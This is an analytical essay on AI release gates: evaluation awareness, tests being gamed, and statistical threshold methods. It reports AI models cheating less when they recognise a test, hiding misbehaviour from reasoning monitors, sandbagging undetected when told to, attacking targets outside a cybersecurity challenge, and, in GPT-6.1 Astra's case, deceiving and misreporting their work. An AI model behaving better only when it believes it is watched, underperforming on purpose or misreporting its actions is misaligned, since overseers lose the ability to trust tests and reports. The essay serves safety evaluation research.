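*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers can look for it in the model's internal activity or in its chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before it answers.

Hobbhahn reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, first noticed evaluation awareness arising spontaneously with a Claude model, in 1% or 2% of cases. In a later training run at OpenAI, the rate rose from 2% at an early checkpoint to 20.6% at a late one.

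Rates are higher in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo and from a simulation of coding work inside OpenAI. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures, which come from internal activity. Anthropic counts a test transcript only if a judge finds that awareness shaped a concrete choice.

| Measurement | Newer model | Comparison model |
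|---|---|---|
| Awareness in written reasoning, Apollo's tests | GPT-6 Astra, 41.1% | GPT-5.5, 27.7% |
| Awareness in written reasoning, simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra, 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.8% |
| Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice, Anthropic's audit | Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% | Claude Mythos 5.1, 35% |

The rows use different tests and definitions, so they can't be used to rank the companies' models. Apollo's rate for Astra rose to 50.6% at the model's highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because there was so much awareness and only three days of testing.

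thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found still more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon also shows much more awareness than earlier Gemini models, though the effect on its results is unclear.

### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

A stricter release threshold can favour models that merely look safe only if those models behave better when they notice they are being tested. A model could notice every test and still behave exactly as it would in deployment.

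Some experiments suggest that a model can look safer in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Hobbhahn describes one in which a model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed thoughts about being tested from its reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a test built to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same sentence reduced Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

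These results, which peralice calls very tentative, illustrate how awareness can distort a score without reversing a ranking. The label doubled the gap between the two models' cheating rates, from 23 percentage points to 46, but Fable 5.2 cheated less with or without it. A gate that allowed a cheating rate of up to 10% would pass only Fable 5.2 on the labelled test and neither model on the unlabelled one.

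Awareness can also make a model look worse. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. If Astra attacked only when it correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, the test would overstate the danger. But AISI notes that other developers' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before acting outside their limits.

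So a gatekeeper can't tell from a high rate of awareness which way to correct a score. cheema makes this criticism of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2, which gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. Monitors that read a model's reasoning miss anything the model doesn't write down. The evaluators were also mostly models from the same family as Opus 4.8, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

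*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* criticises a test in which models worked on extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a service outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt to do so in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The critique argues that the setup was probably easy to recognise as a test, and that in at least half the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI says this reasoning was mostly about whether the problems were intentionally impossible. OpenAI also built the test after the incident that inspired it and didn't train Astra on environments designed to match it. Astra may really have improved, but recognising the test may have contributed to its result.

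### Tests that resemble deployment

The best reply to this worry is that a gatekeeper can partly observe the missing trait. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple model to show how much realistic tests could help. In the model, a company gives a coding AI 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it never produces insecure code in the tests. Before the tests, there is a 50% chance that the AI is misaligned and would prefer to write insecure code once released.

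If a misaligned AI had a fixed 1% chance of failing each test, a perfect record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a perfect record would be no evidence of alignment if the AI could always recognise a test and its goals concerned only deployment.

If a misaligned AI can't tell tests from real use, it has to behave the same way in both. If it also gains nothing from release unless it misbehaves, its best strategy is to misbehave on about one in every 1,000 inputs. This gives it a 37% chance of passing and leads to about 10 security flaws in deployment. A perfect record lowers the chance that a model is misaligned from 50% to about 27%. Making the gate stricter by doubling the number of tests would make deployment safer here, because the AI would misbehave half as often and the expected number of flaws would halve. But the chance that a passing model is misaligned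 would stay at about 27%.

This protection can fail if real use sometimes contains unmistakable signs that it is not a test, and no test reproduces those signs. Kovařík and colleagues show that running more tests may then not improve the chance of catching a misaligned AI.

OpenAI tried to make a test realistic by replaying 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, with new responses from Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The relative difference was slightly larger when OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. A language model asked to pick out the real interaction chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

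This is better evidence about ordinary use than an artificial scenario, but the drop may overstate how much the models' behaviour improved. OpenAI used a monitor to judge misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and other tests found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information.

### Internal measurements and monitoring after release

Internal measurements can reveal evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". Researchers can also suppress the internal signals associated with this awareness and see whether behaviour changes. Hobbhahn describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which suppressing some signals linked to fake or suspicious content reduced expressed awareness and increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing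 a signal may have other effects on the model, so it is still uncertain whether the reduced awareness caused the change in behaviour.

Monitoring can reveal how a model behaves in actual use, but some harm may have occurred by then. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use for signs of misalignment, internally and among customers, and initially restricted the model's internal use before giving more staff access. Evidence from incidents can also change an earlier assessment. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

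Even a short trial in real use could make a large difference in the example with 1,000 candidates. Suppose a gate allows up to four failures in the 50 scenarios. Each model that passes then does 20 monitored tasks that it can't distinguish from ordinary work, and is approved if it fails no more than two. About 546 safe models and 12 unsafe ones would pass both stages, so 98% of the approved models would be safe. The strict gate, which allowed no failures, approved only 78 safe models, 67% of all those it approved. The advantage of the trial depends on the monitor noticing misbehaviour and on the trial being contained enough that failures do little damage.

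### Dangerous-capability tests

A model passes a test of a dangerous ability by scoring low. Such a test can establish the model's minimum level of ability, but not its maximum. The model may score below its true ability because the evaluators used poor prompts or had too little time, or because it deliberately underperformed.

Suppose one model has a true ability of 50 and scores 50, while another has a true ability of 70 but scores only 40 because the evaluators failed to bring out its full ability. Both models pass if the limit is 60, and their average ability is 60. If the limit is lowered to 45, only the more dangerous model passes. This can happen only if more capable models score much further below their true ability than less capable ones do. If every model scored about 10 points too low, a stricter limit would still remove the most capable ones first.

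Deliberate underperformance could produce such a pattern. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so undetected by monitors designed to catch it. This doesn't show that Astra tends to underperform unprompted.

### What OpenAI's rejection of GPT-6.1 Astra shows

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because its behaviour fell short of the company's release standard. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and reporting on its work. Jain also told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through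 obstacles, according to Digital Trends.

In the example with three kinds of model, GPT-6.1 Astra counts as openly unsafe because its faults appeared under test. A stricter gate improves the passing group by rejecting such models. But the rejection provides almost no evidence about whether the models that passed behave equally well when they don't suspect a test, because a gate would reject GPT-6.1 Astra for these faults whether the others were truly safe or only safe under test.

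OpenAI plans to train the rejected model's base further with reinforcement learning and use it in later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. That training could correct the faults everywhere or mainly in situations that resemble the tests, and a better score on the same tests wouldn't show which had happened.

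## How can a gatekeeper choose a threshold when the tests are incomplete?

A gatekeeper who suspects that a threshold is too strict can compare how well the models just above it perform in deployment with how well the average passing model does. If the models just above the threshold are better, a small increase in the threshold would lower the average quality of the released models.

### How many models the comparison needs

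Suppose deployed quality has an SD of 10 points within each group, and the gatekeeper wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 5 points with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent models needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 5² ≈ 63

Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many. The gatekeeper should leave the marginal models out of the comparison group, because including them shrinks the gap without changing its sign.

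A company could do this with internal checkpoints if its staff can try them on real work. A training sweep, which trains many versions with different settings, can produce hundreds of checkpoints. But a developer that used only its public releases, at ten a year, would need more than 12 years to collect 126 models, and by then both the models and their uses would have changed.

Pollanen also points out that checkpoints from one training run are correlated, so they don't automatically count as independent observations. Suppose each run supplies ten checkpoints to one of the two groups, and the correlation in quality between checkpoints from the same run is 0.5. Each group then needs 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as many checkpoints as it would if they were independent, or about 350 from 35 runs.

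The calculation also assumes an optimistically small spread in quality. In the earlier pool of generalists and test-fitted models, quality among models that pass a threshold of 80 has a standard deviation of about 26. Models scoring exactly 80 are on average 7.6 points better than the passing group, but detecting that gap would take about 180 models in each group, and only about 51 of the 1,000 candidates pass.

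Even a large study of this kind measures only the selection effect. In the example of two developers who split a training budget between skills, raising the threshold from 60 to 63 lowers the average, because the smaller developer then neglects the untested skill even more. The comparison would still favour a stricter threshold, because the marginal model at 60 is well below average.

### Certifying a gate from labelled models

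A gatekeeper may instead want a guarantee about the models that a gate clears. Pollanen gives a procedure that needs no model of how the test results are correlated. It uses labelled models, which someone has already judged acceptable or unacceptable, and it has four steps:

1. Fix the tests and a shortlist of J gates without looking at the labelled models.
2. For each gate, count how many acceptable and unacceptable models clear it.
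3. From these counts, use the binomial distribution to calculate a lower limit L on the share of all acceptable models that would clear the gate, and an upper limit U on the share of unacceptable ones. Each limit has a probability of at most δ/2J of being wrong, so all 2J limits hold together with a probability of at least 1 − δ.
4. Choose the most lenient gate for which L / (L + ΩU) reaches the target, where Ω is the number of unacceptable candidates per acceptable one.

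The expression in the last step is a lower limit on precision, the chance that a cleared model is acceptable. If none of N unacceptable models clears the gate, U is 1 − (δ/2J)^(1/N). The table shows how large N must be in that case when δ is 5%. The rows with a shortlist of 20 are Pollanen's examples, and the others apply the same formula.

| Target precision | Unacceptable candidates per acceptable one | Gates on the shortlist | Lower limit on acceptable models kept | Unacceptable models needed |
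|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 20 | 9.7% | 682,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 20 | 30% | 221,000 |
| 99% | 100 | 1 | 30% | 122,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 | 60% | 552 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 60% | 54 |

The gatekeeper also needs enough acceptable models to establish the limit in the fourth column. No developer is likely to have 221,000 independent, labelled models, so a 99% guarantee is impractical when good candidates are this rare. A weaker guarantee may be feasible if earlier stages have already removed most weak candidates. But if just one of the 54 unacceptable models cleared the gate, the guaranteed precision would drop from 90% to about 86%.

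The procedure still works when the tests are incomplete, provided that the labels are based on how the models perform in deployment. A model that passes every test but performs badly in deployment then counts as a false clearance. In the earlier pool, where ten of 1,000 bad models pass every test, a sample of 552 bad models would contain five or six such models on average, so the gate would almost certainly fail to qualify. If the labels came from the same tests as the gate, none of these models would be counted as false clearances.

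Pollanen warns that recalculating the limits as data arrive and stopping once the gate qualifies would invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't cover a single model that the developer later picks from those cleared. A good gate may fail to qualify because the sample is too small.

### Why published tests narrow training

Developers who know the tests can train for them, so a gatekeeper also has to decide how much to reveal. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this decision as a game. An evaluator wants models to do well on every task that matters, weighted by how often people need it, but knows only some of those tasks. It announces how it will choose tests and calculate scores. A developer, which cares only about its published score and may know of tasks the evaluator doesn't, then decides what model to build. The evaluator then runs the test and publishes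 the score.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer gains nothing from improving skills the tests leave out. Truong and colleagues prove that no such set can guarantee the best model for society if it omits part of what matters. Their proof adds an untested task that matters a great deal and is done best by a different model. This is a worst case, so published tests could still work well where training for them also improves the untested skills.

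The alternative is for the evaluator to draw one task at random from a private collection. The developer then maximises

Σ π(f) × performance on task f

where π(f) is how likely the developer thinks task f is to be drawn. It therefore has a reason to train for every task that it thinks might appear, even one for which the evaluator has no test.

The benefit depends entirely on the developer's beliefs. Suppose the earlier developer, with a training budget of 10 and a model whose deployed quality is the mean of two skills, now wants the highest expected score.

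| Believed chance that the test covers skill 2 | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Deployed quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.2 | 0 | 31.6 |
| 10% | 62.9 | 7.0 | 34.9 |
| 30% | 58.1 | 24.9 | 41.5 |
| 50% | 44.7 | 44.7 | 44.7 |

In any of these rows, the evaluator might have no test of skill 2. If the developer learned there was no test, quality would fall back to 31.6. Overestimating the chance is harmful too, since a belief of 90% gives the same quality as one of 10%.

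Truong and colleagues limit the loss from wrong beliefs to

4B × TV(μ, π)

Here μ is the true importance of each task, and B is the largest possible performance difference between any two models on one task. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between μ and π. When the developer's beliefs match what society needs, the loss is zero. Otherwise the limit is very loose. For the 30% belief in the table, it allows a loss of about 51 points, while the actual loss is 3.2. Since no loss can exceed B, the limit is uninformative once TV reaches 0.25.

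In the game the developer wants a high score, whereas a release gate rewards only passing. The developer in the table can reach 44.7 on both skills. If the gate requires 44 on whichever skill the evaluator draws, a balanced model will certainly pass. If the gate requires 50, the developer can't train a model that would pass on both skills. Its best chance is to train for the skill it thinks more likely to come up, just as it would for a published test. So a private test gives this developer a reason to train broadly only if it can reach the threshold on every skill it expects to be tested.

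### Repeated use reveals a private test

A score based on one task is very noisy. Averaging k tasks divides the variance by about k, but it also shows the developer more of the collection each time. Truong and colleagues analyse a developer that starts with correct beliefs about what matters and updates them after seeing which tasks the evaluator used. After t rounds, the loss is at most

4B × kt / (kt + N)

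where N is the number of tasks that exist. With 400 tasks, this limit becomes uninformative after the developer has seen about 133. That takes 133 rounds at one task per round but only seven at 20. The formula gives the most that leakage could cost, and the real loss may be much smaller.

The evaluator can counter the leakage by adding tests where its coverage is poor. Truong and colleagues suggest finding these gaps through users' reports of failures. In their model, users encounter all kinds of tasks and are more likely to complain about worse failures, so complaints lead the evaluator to the largest gaps. Complaints would work less well for finding faults that users enjoy. The flattering GPT-4o update, for instance, did well in OpenAI's trial with users.

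To illustrate the theory, Truong and colleagues used the answers of 48 AI models to 13,542 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions. They estimated eight underlying skills and built a pool of 400 tasks. The simulated evaluator knew only four of the skills and 90 of the tasks.

A developer that knew about all eight skills and could practise on enough tasks came close to the best possible model for society when the tests were random and private, but not when they were published, however many tasks the evaluator released. Over 200 rounds without new tests, the loss kept growing, and it grew faster when the evaluator revealed more tasks per round. When the evaluator kept correcting its coverage, the loss rose and then fell. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and correcting coverage slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

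They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but it is only a rough guide. In one setting the formula gave about 12, while 34 did best in simulation, although a wide range of choices did almost as well. In another setting it gave about 10, while 3 did best in simulation.

Private tests are useful in the simulation because it assumes that skills conflict. A developer has a fixed capacity, so improving one skill always weakens another, whereas real training sometimes improves both. The simulation also includes only one developer. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model several developers that compete by choosing how much training to aim at a leaderboard.

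*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader simulation, with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks over 40 rounds. Keeping the benchmarks private brought scores closer to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few, depending on which skills the private version gave more weight. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions.

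Secret tests also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't check them, and a company that both runs the test and sells services to developers may favour its clients. Truong, Wang and colleagues also point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that evaluators often have to send questions to the developer's own servers, where the developer can record them. They propose hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test measures and the evidence for this, as the makers of the SAT, an American college admissions test, do.

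### Testing version after version

Developers can also overfit to a test without seeing its questions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep those that raise their score on a fixed benchmark. A false promotion is a change that the system keeps even though it doesn't improve performance on the wider range of tasks the benchmark represents.

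False promotions have three sources. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by chance. Testing for many rounds creates more opportunities for a weak candidate to pass by chance. Each decision also reveals something about the benchmark, which the system can use in its next proposal.

A threshold that looks strict can let a useless change through by luck alone. Suppose a system proposes eight useless changes a round for 200 rounds, and each must beat the current version by 3 standard errors. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 1,600 passes is about 88%.

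This gets worse when the system proposing changes learns from past decisions. If ten useless changes each do 1.5 standard errors better by luck, a change that combines them does about 4.7 standard errors better, even though it is useless too. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold gates, a system that sees only the decisions can make a false promotion almost certain if the threshold doesn't rise fast enough. Before the first promotion, the threshold has to be roughly √(2 ln N) standard errors, where N is the number of candidates tested, which is 3.8 for 1,600 candidates. After that, it has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of promotions.

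Their method, REUSE, tells the system only which change it kept, if any. It then divides a total error allowance of α among all the histories of decisions that could have occurred. In round t, after p promotions and with K candidates per round, each comparison may have an error probability of at most

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p+1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose the p earlier rounds that had a promotion. With a probability of at least 1 − α, every change that REUSE keeps is then a real improvement.

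The guarantee holds only if the benchmark played no part in development and nothing from it leaks except the decisions. The guarantee also makes improvements harder to prove in later rounds. Suppose the benchmark has 10,000 tasks, each round has eight candidates, α is 5%, and each candidate's result differs from the current version's on 5% of tasks. The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is then about 0.8 percentage points in the first round and about 2.2 points by round 100, after five promotions.

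Sun and colleagues tested the method on a system that used a small language model to improve a program for classifying types of forest. They ran each method 30 times, with 200 rounds per run, and checked the results on 50,000 separate examples. The table gives false promotions across all 30 runs and the average final improvement in percentage points.

| Rule for keeping a change | False promotions, 2,000 test examples | Improvement, 2,000 test examples | False promotions, 10,000 test examples | Improvement, 10,000 test examples |
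|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score that beats the current version | 75 | 7.04 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Each candidate tested at the 5% level | 4 | 6.45 | 3 | 7.23 |
| A 5% allowance split equally over all comparisons | 0 | 2.35 | 0 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 | 7.02 | 0 | 7.19 |

With the smaller test set, about 19% of the changes the simplest rule kept were false promotions, but its final program was as good as the one from REUSE. So avoiding false promotions matters more when users receive every promoted version than when they receive only the last. The comparison with the equal split is also not quite fair, because only REUSE let the language model develop a draft on development data before submitting it.

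A stricter gate is the right remedy here because most false promotions come from luck. But the guarantee covers only the kind of task in the benchmark, so REUSE could certify a change that improves performance on those tasks while making the model less cautious.

### The objective determines the threshold

A gatekeeper needs to choose an objective even if it knows the quality of every candidate. Suppose the net benefit of releasing a model is its quality minus 50. The total benefit is then highest if the gatekeeper approves every model whose expected quality is above 50, even if this lowers the average quality of released models. The table applies this objective and two others to the pool of 900 generalists and 100 test-fitted models.

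| Objective | Threshold | Models released | Test-fitted models released | Average quality | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total contribution | 50 | 857 | 99 | 59.1 | 7,800 |
| Highest average quality | 64 | 397 | 86 | 61.8 | 4,700 |
| No more than ten test-fitted models | 88 | 12 | 10 | 41.7 | −100 |

The threshold of 88 looks like a very poor choice under the first two objectives, since most of the few models it passes are bad. It could still be the right choice if each test-fitted model had a small chance of causing a disaster that the quality scale doesn't capture.

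The gatekeeper can also investigate the highest-scoring models before release, because models in this pool that score above about 86 have an expected quality below 50. Rejecting them automatically would be a mistake, because some are the best generalists, and developers of test-fitted models could aim for a lower score.

### Four responses to a suspected reversal

| Response | Main cost | Objective it serves |
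|---|---|---|
| Broaden the tests | Expert work to write new tests and keep replacing them | A better average without releasing more models |
| Add a floor on a missing skill | Fewer models pass, including some good ones | Preventing failures in that skill |
| Lower the threshold | More bad releases | A better average, with more good models kept |
| Release in stages | Delay, monitoring and harm to early users | Measuring quality before most users are exposed |

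Broadening the tests addresses the cause of the problem, and existing benchmarks have large gaps. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared the questions in these benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the EU's AI Act. It found no questions about models evading human oversight, replicating or improving themselves, or doing AI research. Handling several kinds of data, such as text and images, accounted for 81.3% of the questions on capabilities.

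*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that replacing outdated questions becomes more expensive as models improve, because few experts can write questions that still distinguish between strong models. Even new questions may not be enough. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough to train for, and recommends adding evaluations in messier, more open-ended settings.

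A floor is a better choice when the gatekeeper knows which essential skill the tests leave out and can test it well, though developers may train for the new test as they did for the old ones.

Lowering the threshold is the easiest response, and it takes effect immediately. In the mixed pool, lowering it from 80 to 65 raises the average by about 10 points but releases 53 more test-fitted models. A gatekeeper who mainly fears a single harmful release might therefore keep the stricter threshold and accept the lower average.

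Staged release gives a new model to a small group of users first, and to more people only if it works well. It suits a developer with few releases, who can compare the candidates directly instead of estimating a pattern across dozens of models. If users find about half of a model's work acceptable, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two candidates takes about 1,570 tasks for each, at the same power and significance level as before. A developer with a popular product could collect that many quickly.

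A developer could also include some candidates that narrowly failed the gate, if they seem safe enough for a limited trial. Their results would show what kind of models a lower threshold would let through, which the developer can't learn from approved models alone.

Rare failures take much longer to find. To be 95% confident that a model fails seriously less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 uses without a serious failure. If the true rate were one in 10,000, users would suffer about three such failures during the trial. That may be acceptable if each failure loses a file that the user can restore. If one failure could be catastrophic, the developer needs a strict minimum for the relevant skill before anyone uses the model.
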